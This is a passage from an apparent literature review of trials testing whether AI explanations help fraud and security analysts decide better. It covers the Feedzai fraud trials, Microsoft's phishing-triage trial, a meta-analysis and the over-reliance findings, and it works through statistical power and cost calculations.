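*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that DrugExplorer's users wanted more specific detail and did not find the abstractions useful or close to how they normally reason. This is consistent with the preference for text in Armgaan and colleagues' study, since text and diagrams can each be specific or abstract. The finding suggests that a summary for experts should expand to show the individual links behind it.

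The TxGNN study came closer to measuring decisions. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions that a drug would treat a disease, of which 12 were correct. The explanations were paths linking the drug to the disease. Accuracy was 46 per cent higher with the explanations (p = 0.044), and confidence was 49 per cent higher (p = 0.004). Participants also took longer, because they compared the paths with what they already knew.

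The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because three-quarters of the predictions were correct, so a participant who accepted every one would have scored 75 per cent. If the 46 per cent is a relative increase, accuracy without explanations was at most 68 per cent, and people could have improved just by accepting more predictions. Accepting more would help with a model that is right three times out of four, but not with fraud alerts that are mostly false. The overall figure does not measure whether participants also became better at rejecting the four wrong predictions. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* calls this a small human study that supports the paths' usefulness for interpretation but does not confirm the proposed drug mechanisms.

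None of these studies randomly assigned professional fraud or security analysts to see GNN subgraphs and then measured their decisions. Bank experts only approved SEFraud's explanations, and eBay experts only rated nodes for xFraud. The TxGNN result is a reason to run such a trial, but medical experts judging a drug at leisure face a different task from analysts working through a queue of alerts.

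### Tools for security analysts

Security analysts often have more alerts than they can investigate. *ILLUMINATI* (He, Ji and Huang, 2023) cites a figure of 17,000 alerts a week for most US organisations, of which staff properly investigate 4 per cent. The paper's explainer, also called Illuminati, scores nodes, edges and each node's own features. It can therefore show that one feature mattered for one node and a different feature for another, which GNNExplainer cannot do because it applies the same feature mask to every node.

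He and colleagues tested Illuminati on GNNs that look for security flaws in program code and in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. They report that 87.6 per cent of its subgraphs kept the model's original prediction, compared with 77.3 per cent for earlier methods. They also claim that experts in the field can easily understand the explanations, but they base this on case studies they interpreted themselves rather than on a test with analysts.

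One of these cases shows why He and colleagues' own reading of the explanations is weak evidence. The program used memory after releasing it, and the highlighted lines matched what a human would pick out, so they conclude that the model's decision-making agrees with human knowledge. But the model's probability for the full program was 0.980, and it fell by 0.966 when the model received only the highlighted part. The explanation was plausible but far from sufficient to reproduce the prediction. The three other explainers did slightly worse on the same program, so the unusual shape of such a small graph may be partly responsible.

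Another case shows a more convincing use of explanations, which is helping developers improve training data. For a program with a faulty pointer, Illuminati highlighted a condition on line 6 instead of the faulty use on line 7. He et al. compared the program with a safe version from the same dataset and found that the conditions differed, which gave the GNN a shortcut. An analyst who has to decide whether one program is safe would still need to find line 7.

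PROVEX explains alerts from KAIROS, a GNN that monitors events on a computer, such as a program opening a file. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from earlier activity and raises an alert when enough events have high prediction error. Dhanuka and Rastogi applied PROVEX to a known attack in a public dataset. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 exceeded the error threshold. PROVEX explains at most 25 events in each 15-minute window, or 125 over the five windows of the attack. An analyst therefore sees explanations for only a small selection of events, even before any edge cut-off applies.

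The selected edges did affect the model's output. When Dhanuka and Rastogi removed the edge from the web server to the command shell, the anomaly score fell by 78 per cent and the alert disappeared. Removing either of two low-ranked edges lowered the score by 3 per cent or less. They report that GNNExplainer has a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15, which correspond to fidelity+ and fidelity−. But their sample report for one event gives a sufficiency of 0.81, defined so that higher is better. Without a label saying whether higher or lower is better, an analyst could easily mistake a good score for a bad one.

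The evidence that PROVEX helps analysts is a qualitative case study. Dhanuka and Rastogi compared the original alert, which gives a time range and a list of the programs and files involved, with PROVEX's more detailed report. They concluded from their own analysis and feedback from peers that the report directs attention to the malicious events. They ran no formal user study, so they cannot tell how much faster or more accurate an investigation becomes. They have not yet built the planned dashboard, so the current output consists of data files, a text summary and graph drawings.

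The same case study includes a false alarm. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events, including unusual activity by a system maintenance process. The explanation correctly highlighted the events that triggered the alert. An analyst might recognise them as routine maintenance and dismiss the alert, or might take them as further evidence of an attack. Testing only with known attacks would not reveal this risk.

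### What transaction-monitoring staff need

Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, held 23 interviews with developers, model validators, investigators and risk managers at a European bank about explanations for its money-laundering alerts. The bank's model is a random forest, not a GNN, and scores alerts from 1 to 100 after fixed rules have raised them.

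The bank tried two ways of using the scores. In the first, the model automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20 per cent, and a dedicated team checked the closures. In the second, planners used the scores to send the most suspicious alerts to investigators first. Gerlings and Constantiou found that the explanation people needed depended on who was liable for the decision, which differed between the two arrangements. They also concluded that explanations tied to a case's context can support auditing and may reduce bias in an investigator's judgement.

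Graph explainers have trouble explaining why an alert was closed automatically. If C were the only account that had paid T, the model would give a fraud probability of 8 per cent and the bank could close the alert. But C's payment slightly raises the risk, so no payment supports the prediction "honest", and GNNExplainer would have nothing useful to highlight. An auditor would learn more from a statement of what would have kept the alert open, such as two further payments from senders as risky as A. One investigator told Gerlings and Constantiou that the main risk of automatic closure was having to reinvestigate closed alerts. Saving such a statement with each alert would give investigators a place to start.

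Some banks already give investigators a simpler explanation of alerts than a graph. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes a bank that shows its money-laundering investigators the most important features behind each alert, calculated with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. At a second bank, the intended users are analysts who specialise in recognising integrity risks, so an explanation in data science terms would not suit them. A graph explanation has to add something to a list of features, most obviously the names of the accounts involved and the route the money took.

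Investigators may also want to test an explanation. Habibi and colleagues recommend that displays let users ask "why not" and "what if" questions and compare cases. Singh and Mukherjea's dashboard does part of this by letting users edit the graph and rerun the model. In their example with four nearly equal scores, the GNN had put the paper in the wrong subject. Removing one link corrected the prediction, an effect that the scores alone could not have shown. They did not test the dashboard with users and say it still needs formal studies.

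A fraud team could offer the same function through a checkbox beside each payment. An analyst who learns that payment A was wages can untick it, and the new probability is a fair estimate of what the model would have predicted without that payment. However, unticking payments until the flag disappears does not show whether T is honest.

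## Testing whether fraud and security analysts decide better

Tests of whether explanations help fraud and security analysts decide better have used feature attributions, charts or text rather than GNN subgraphs. A feature attribution scores how much each item of data raised or lowered the model's output. It mostly highlights data already on the analyst's screen, whereas a subgraph can include an account that the analyst would not have looked up. The effects may therefore differ in size for graph explanations, but the trial methods still apply, as does much of the evidence about how analysts react when a score or a reason appears beside a case.

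### Two fraud trials with the same three analysts

Some early evaluations simulated human behaviour instead of testing analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) cites a fraud example from 2019 by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, who proposed helping experts process fraud alerts with case-based reasoning, which draws on similar past cases. Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested three professional analysts on real transactions.

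The transactions came from the online merchant whose analysts review transactions that a random forest gives middling scores. The analysts judged 200 transactions from the data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and, for each of three explainers, 300 with the score and an explanation. The explainers were SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the random forest's output for slightly altered copies of a transaction) and TreeInterpreter (which adds up how the prediction changes at each split in the trees). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

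Analysts' accuracy was 62.0 per cent with the data alone, 51.0 per cent with the score, and between 56.5 and 59.7 per cent with explanations. Half the transactions were fraudulent, so accuracy with the score was about the same as random guessing would give. An average decision took 59.5 seconds with the data alone, 44.6 with the score, and between 43.0 and 50.3 with explanations.

The gain from explanations over the score alone was not statistically significant. The largest gain, from 51.0 to 59.7 per cent with SHAP, has a p-value of about 0.055 in a simple test, or 0.16 after correcting for the three explainers tested. Jesus and colleagues chose a sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 8 or 9. They also report that explanations made the analysts agree with one another more often than the score alone did, but their percentages imply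 only 10 to 13 shared transactions per condition, too few to support a conclusion.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Feedzai then repeated the trial with the same merchant, model and analysts, but with transactions the analysts had not seen. They changed the parts of the design that differed most from the analysts' real job.

| | 2021 trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
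| Share of cases that were fraud | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the real rate |
| Choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or escalate |
| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy, fraud caught, false alarms | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The random placebo listed features picked at random from the model's inputs. The irrelevant placebo listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. Without placebos, researchers cannot tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or just from the presence of an extra panel.

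Amarasinghe and colleagues published these results in 2024. "Regret" is the percentage of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, retest | Fraud caught, retest | Regret, retest | Mean time, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
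| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

The score cut the average decision time by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001) and raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03), but did not significantly reduce regret. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP used here, added 16 seconds to the average decision, and TreeInterpreter added 14. Regret and accuracy were about the same with placebo explanations as with real ones.

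Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the 2021 trial, which they say found that explanations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The 2021 paper calls that gain non-significant, so the two trials' results on explanations are closer than that description suggests. The results clearly conflict on the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by 6 in the retest.

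The resampling probably explains much of this conflict. The model learned from ordinary traffic, and about 15 per cent of the transactions in its review band are fraudulent. When the researchers raised that share to half without adjusting the scores, every score was too low. An analyst who trusted the scores would have approved too many frauds. In the retest, the scores matched the cases again and the analysts benefited from them.

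### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy treats a blocked $20 sale and a missed $2,000 fraud as equal mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues replace it with "percent dollar regret", which compares the revenue the merchant would realise from the analysts' decisions with the revenue from perfect ones:

regret = [ Σ_blocked (β + δλ) · v + Σ_missed α · v ] / Σ_legitimate (1 + λ) · v.

Here v is the value of a purchase. The first sum covers legitimate purchases that the analyst blocked, the second covers frauds that the analyst approved, and the third covers all legitimate purchases. λ is a customer's future business as a multiple of the current purchase, which the researchers set to 3. β is the chance that blocking a purchase loses the sale (0.5), and δ is the chance that it loses the customer (0.1). α is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the purchase, including the surcharge and the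 risk of attracting more fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews ten legitimate purchases and one fraudulent one, each worth $100. Perfect decisions would bring in 10 × (1 + 3) × $100 = $4,000, counting future business. Blocking one legitimate purchase costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, or 2 per cent of that total. Missing the fraud costs 3 × $100 = $300, or 7.5 per cent.

The paper gives the value of α as −3 but adds it in the formula, which would make a missed fraud reduce regret by 7.5 per cent. The −3 makes sense as a contribution to revenue, since $4,000 − $300 = $3,700 is 92.5 per cent of what was possible, but in the formula for losses α must be +3. The published results support this reading. Assuming a 15 per cent fraud rate and purchases of equal value, the error rates in the score-only condition give a regret of 9.1 per cent with +3, close to the reported 8.9, and a negative regret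 with −3.

Under these costs, blocking a purchase is the better choice once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21 per cent (0.8 / 3.8), not 50 per cent. An analyst who approved every purchase would have higher accuracy (85 per cent) than any condition of the retest, but also higher regret (about 13 per cent). Similarly, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the trial, though the differences were smaller and neither was significant.

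The score helped analysts block fewer honest customers, lowering the false alarm rate from 18.7 to 12 per cent, but they caught almost exactly the same share of fraud. The merchant loses much more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm, so the lower false alarm rate saved little money and the score did not reduce regret.

Some inputs are rough. Customers returned to the merchant 2.3 times a year on average, which suggested a value for λ, but β is close to a guess. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many combinations, with α from 1 to 6 in size and λ from 0 to 5, and never found a significant difference in regret between conditions. The choice of values can still change the percentages a lot. If λ were 0, the two mistakes in the example would cost 5 and 30 per cent instead of 2 and 7.5. A bank that freezes accounts would need its own figures, because a customer who cannot access their salary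 for a week suffers a different loss from one whose purchase fails.

### How much the null result rules out

Five hundred transactions per condition sounds like a lot, but the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects on decisions. For two conditions with accuracy near 82 per cent, and treating each decision as independent, the smallest difference that a trial would detect four times out of five is about

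2.8 × √(2 × 0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 0.068,

or 7 points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a 10 per cent level, which lowers this to 6 points. Detecting a rise from 82 to 85 per cent would take about 2,400 transactions per condition at the usual level.

Accuracy averaged 82.0 per cent across the three explainers, against 82.2 per cent with the score alone. The 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 4. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the explanations could still help enough to matter to a merchant reviewing thousands of transactions a week.

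The trial is even less conclusive about missed fraud, the costliest mistake. At a 15 per cent fraud rate, each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points in the share caught. Analysts caught 49 per cent of frauds with the score alone and about 39 per cent with real explanations. This difference could be chance, since a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.12, but a true fall of 10 points would matter a great deal. The trial therefore doesn't show that explanations are harmless apart from the delay.

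The calculation also treats 500 decisions by three people as if 500 people had made one each. One analyst worked much faster than the other two. The researchers controlled for this in a regression and still found that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter added about 16 and 14 seconds. The regression adjusts for differences among these three analysts but can't show how a fourth would respond, and the interviews suggest that responses vary. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and sped up as a result, while another checked each explanation against the data.

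### Delays, escalations and the order of the conditions

The retest's average times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated transaction, to allow for the senior analyst's work. Subtracting the penalty gives a rough estimate of how long the analysts themselves took.

| Shown to analysts | Mean time | Escalated | Mean time without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 43.8 s |
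| Data and score | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38.1 s |
| With SHAP | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 42.1 s |
| With random features | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49.1 s |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 52.6 s |

The score saved 28 seconds, about 22 from fewer escalations and only about 6 from analysts working faster. SHAP added 16 seconds, 6 from five extra escalations in 500 transactions and 10 from the analysts' own time. Both placebos added at least as much analyst time as SHAP did, so most of the delay seems to come from reading another panel, whatever it contains.

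The order of the conditions complicates every comparison. All three analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the two placebos mixed together. Practice may account for some of the time saved by the score. It can't explain why the analysts slowed down with SHAP, since practice should have made them faster by then, but the novelty of the first explanation panel might explain it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

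Approvals also rose, from 72 per cent of transactions at the start of the trial to 86 per cent at the end. If the analysts were gradually becoming more lenient for reasons unrelated to the explanations, they would have missed more fraud in the later conditions anyway. The trial cannot separate the effect of growing leniency from a harmful effect of the explanations.

Changes in the analysts' confidence are harder to explain by order. They were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. The increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. With the placebos, which came last, confidence fell back to about the level with the score alone. The analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but the sensible ones did not improve their decisions.

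Their opinions of particular explainers also changed. In 2021, they rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and Jesus and colleagues suggest this was because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90 per cent of its explanations. In the retest, the same analysts were most confident with LIME and rated the quality of its information highest.

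The analysts asked for explanations they could check quickly against the rest of the case, and for a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. One wanted the main evidence in a single window to avoid scrolling. The analysts also missed the regular feedback on mistakes they get at work. With such feedback, they might learn to use explanations better over several weeks, but neither trial tested this.

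### Trials with security analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) ran a much larger trial for Microsoft of one of the company's own products, an AI agent that sorts emails reported by staff as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. The control group saw 25 emails in random order. For a "blind" group, the emails the agent considered malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know that an AI had ordered them. An "aware" group saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts, short written reasons and a note on its usual accuracy.

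Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure combines trial data with a calculation that assumes they review only the emails the agent flags, the control group reviews every email, and the agent makes no mistakes. If 20 per cent of emails are malicious, and the agent catches 80 per cent of those and is right about 80 per cent of the emails it flags, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, 83 per cent of the gain came from reducing and ordering the queue, and 17 per cent from showing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

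To see how analysts respond to the agent's mistakes, Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue. One labelled a malicious email harmless, with a reason taken from a genuine email of the same kind.

| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious": analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "not malicious": analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious": analyst made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
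| Wrongly "not malicious": analyst made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the false reassurance missed the attack nearly three times as often as the control group (p = 0.001). Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking, since they spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails and followed the false alarms hardly more than the control group did. The evidence on false alarms is weak because each person saw only one planted false alarm, which leaves a margin of error of about 19 points on the 6-point difference.

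The trial measures the effect of queue order separately from the rest of the agent's help, but it can't distinguish the effect of the agent's reasons from that of its verdicts, because no group saw verdicts without reasons. The reasons were also in a separate text file that analysts could leave unopened. The verdicts alone could have falsely reassured analysts just as much.

Rajhans (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four styles of explanation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. The styles were a display of the AI's confidence, a written reason, a counterfactual ("if this address were not on a threat list, the alert would have lower priority") and a hybrid that showed confidence first and a reason on request. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each judged four simulated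 alerts in each style, in a varied order.

| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

Counterfactuals, the type of explanation that methods like CF-GNNExplainer produce, led to more correct decisions than written reasons did, but participants took longer and found the work harder. However, every explanation style came with an AI recommendation, and no condition showed the recommendation alone, so the confidence display is the closest to a baseline. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the recommendations were, so participants may have improved just by following good advice more often.

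The statistics look too strong for so small a trial. Each accuracy figure rests on 96 judgements, four per person. With ordinary chance variation in each judgement, these averages would produce an F-statistic (the ratio of the differences between styles to random variation) of about 3, which is barely significant, but Rajhans reports 18.4. She advises caution because of the sample size and calls for larger studies in working security centres. Her "trust calibration" score is a rating of how much people trusted the AI, so it does not measure whether they trusted it more when it was right.

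In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested a tool that selects which data to show. The tool learned from simulated analysts which groups of network data help to classify an alert. Thirteen people each classified twelve alerts: four with all the data on screen, four with only the data the tool selected, and four with the option of switching between the two. Only one of the participants had used an intrusion detection system.

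Participants made 34 of 52 decisions correctly (65.4 per cent) with all the data and 45 of 52 (86.5 per cent) with the selection, and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of false alarm that was also hard for the underlying classifier. When participants could switch between views, accuracy was again 65.4 per cent, but this condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

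Singh and colleagues tested the effect of hiding data and did not compare explanations with no explanations. Participants in all three conditions rated how much they had used the SHAP explanations, so the explanations appear to have been present throughout. The trial is still relevant to fraud teams, because the explanations in the merchant's trials added a panel to an already full screen, while ContextBuddy removed material. A graph explainer could also remove material by hiding every payment outside its subgraph. Analysts would need a way to bring the hidden payments back, since some could count in the customer's favour.

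| Trial | Run by | What differed between conditions | Does it isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Feedzai and the University of Porto | Data, score, explanation | Yes, apart from the fixed order |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Feedzai | Data, score, explanation, placebo | Yes, apart from the fixed order |
| Bono | Microsoft, testing its own product | Queue order, then verdict with reason | No, verdict and reason came together |
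| Rajhans | Palo Alto Networks | Style of explanation | No, every condition had an explanation |
| Singh and colleagues | CSIRO | Amount of data shown | No, explanations appeared throughout |

### Designing a sound trial of graph explanations

A trial of GNN explanations needs to compare the decisions analysts make when they see the model's score and an explanation with those they make when they see only the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues call for this comparison and criticise a 2018 trial with five anaesthetists for testing a risk prediction and a SHAP explanation only together.

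Graphs raise a further problem, because a subgraph can give the analyst new data as well as an explanation. If only the explanation group could see who had paid whom, any improvement might come from the payment records. Every group should therefore be able to open the same payment network. For an account with 40 payments, the conditions could be:

- the network alone;
- the network and the model's score;
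- the network and the score, with the explainer's five payments highlighted;
- the network and the score, with five random payments highlighted.

The difference between the second and third conditions measures the value of the explanation. The random highlights test whether marking any five payments would have the same effect, by giving the analyst a place to start. The bank should use closed cases for the trial so that misleading highlights can't harm a customer. Another condition could highlight the five largest payments.

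Each analyst should work in every condition, in an order that varies between analysts, and each case should appear in different conditions for different analysts, so that neither practice nor an unusually hard set of cases favours one condition. Analysts should train with feedback beforehand, since they may use an unfamiliar display badly. The instructions should also ask them to work at their normal pace, because some of the merchant's analysts apparently checked explanations more thoroughly than they would have on live transactions.

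The test should use cases from the score band that analysts review in practice, at the real fraud rate, because the 2021 trial shows how resampling can turn a useful score into a misleading one. It should report results separately for cases where the score favored the correct decision and cases where it favored the wrong one. An explanation that makes people follow the model more closely will improve decisions in the first group and worsen them in the second, and an average could hide both effects.

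The team should choose the main outcome before the trial starts. The natural choice is the cost of wrong decisions, calculated with the bank's own estimates and a range of alternatives. The team should also report missed frauds, false alarms, escalations and the analysts' own time separately, since a combined figure may not show which of these changed. It should record what happened to escalated cases instead of assuming, as in the retest, that senior analysts are always right. Confidence ratings are worth collecting only to flag cases where analysts become more confident but their decisions do not improve.

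The number of cases needed depends on the smallest improvement that would justify the software. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 82 to 85 per cent takes about 2,400 cases per condition. Detecting a rise in the share of fraud caught from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 385 frauds per condition, which at a 15 per cent fraud rate means nearly 2,600 cases. Comparing costs weighted by value may take more, because a few large frauds can dominate the total. Four conditions of 2,400 cases require 9,600 decisions. At 50 seconds each, that is about 133 hours of work, or less than seven hours for each of 20 analysts.

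These figures assume independent decisions, which is badly wrong if each analyst works in only one condition. Suppose each analyst makes 120 decisions, and the correlation between the correctness of any two decisions by the same analyst is just 0.02. The trial would then need 1 + 119 × 0.02 = 3.4 times as many decisions, or about 68 analysts per condition. If every analyst works in every condition, differences in general skill largely cancel out, but differences in how analysts respond to explanations remain. Twenty analysts with 480 cases each would therefore give a more reliable answer than three with 3,200 each.

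## When explanations improve decisions and when they mislead

The fraud and security trials are too few and too small to give a reliable average, so the best estimate of what explanations add comes from pooling experiments in many fields. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In each study people classified cases, and Haag compared the share they got right.

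### A small average gain

Haag compared people who had AI advice and an explanation with people who had no help, using data from 4,589 participants. Haag also compared having both the advice and an explanation with having the advice alone, using data from 7,706 participants.

Only the second comparison isolates the explanation, because the first also counts the benefit of the advice itself.

| Advice with an explanation, compared with | Effect | 95% interval | Variation between studies (I²) |
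|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

The effect is the difference between the groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among participants. When people judge 20 cases each and get about 75 per cent right, chance alone produces a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. With that standard deviation, advice with an explanation raises accuracy about five points above unaided judgement, and about one of those points comes from the explanation. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to reliably detect that one-point difference, which is one reason individual studies disagree.

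I² is the share of the variation in results that is not due to sampling error. In the second comparison, it fell from 50 to 15 per cent when Haag removed five unusual results, while the effect rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. Most of the results are therefore consistent with a small gain, although removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more consistent. In the first comparison, removing three unusual results left I² at 84 per cent. This much variation is unsurprising because the value of advice depends on how much better the AI is than the people it advises.

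Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations. Haag rated 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as having a high risk. Common faults were excluding participants after the experiment had begun and omitting details about random assignment. Compared with advice alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the high-risk studies, a significant difference between groups (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect drops to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero. The paper also reports p = 0.02 for the middle group alone, which cannot be right if its reported interval of −0.04 to 0.25 is correct.

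The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. This is only weak evidence that the types are equally good, because counterfactuals could be twice as helpful as the average explanation or clearly harmful (interval −0.26 to 0.21). Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, though the meta-analysis did not test this. For example, a reader has to imagine a different case to use a counterfactual, which may help someone who is learning but slow down someone who has to classify quickly.

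Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, which would rule out both of the online merchant's fraud trials. The analysis also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't estimate time lost or how serious different mistakes are. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do very little, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Following wrong advice

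One possible reason for the small gain is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, so they follow its advice more often whether it is right or wrong. The extra mistakes then cancel out much of the benefit. In *Does the whole exceed its parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested people on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to that improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The result does not show whether people agreed more because they trusted an AI that gave reasons or because they read the reasons and found them convincing.

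Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the two effects separately. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same label, or a written reason. GPT-4V, a separate model that reads images and text, wrote the reasons, so they did not record how the classifier had reached its prediction.

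The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants had the AI's help.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons produced the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they help on balance only if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time. In the merchant's review band, about 15 per cent of transactions are fraudulent. If a system flagged every transaction in that band as fraud, and analysts reacted to written reasons as these participants did, the reasons would lower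 accuracy by about 5 points. The overall differences between the four displays were not statistically significant, but the extra loss of accuracy from written reasons when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

Participants were poor judges of the written explanations. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness, and when the AI was right, participants did better with low-rated written explanations than with low-rated heat maps or similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The misleading explanations seldom contained invented details. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation noted that the mole was asymmetrical. Participants could see the asymmetry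 in the photograph but would not know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical.

A field experiment on innovation screening found a similar problem among people with a professional interest in the outcome. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for health projects, making 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Press reports describe all the evaluators as experienced, but an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), counts 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

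Lane and colleagues found that the rationales made evaluators follow the AI more closely without improving their decisions, and that both groups with AI did better than the group without. A 2026 version of the paper is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Evaluators with rationales were more likely to follow the AI's advice to reject entries, and they turned down substantially more entries that an expert panel would have put through. The two versions differ on whether explained advice is better than none, but rationales did not improve decisions in either.

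This effect does not show up in the overall rate of agreement, so a manager who tracked only how often staff overruled the system would have missed it. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the 2026 version, puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75 per cent both with and without rationales, compared with 54 per cent for evaluators working alone. The harm seems to have come from which recommendations people followed.

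Okoone also reports that the researchers suggest written reasons may suit fraud detection, where caution is worth more. But rejecting a good entry corresponds to blocking an honest customer, and on the merchant's cost estimates a block saves money only when the chance of fraud is above about 21 per cent. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, the merchant would lose money if the reasons simply made analysts more likely to block any account. The reasons would have to lead analysts to block the right accounts, and the screening experiment gives no sign that reasons help people make that kind of distinction.

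Persuasive wording may matter less than giving a reason at all. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Three groups also saw its reasons, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

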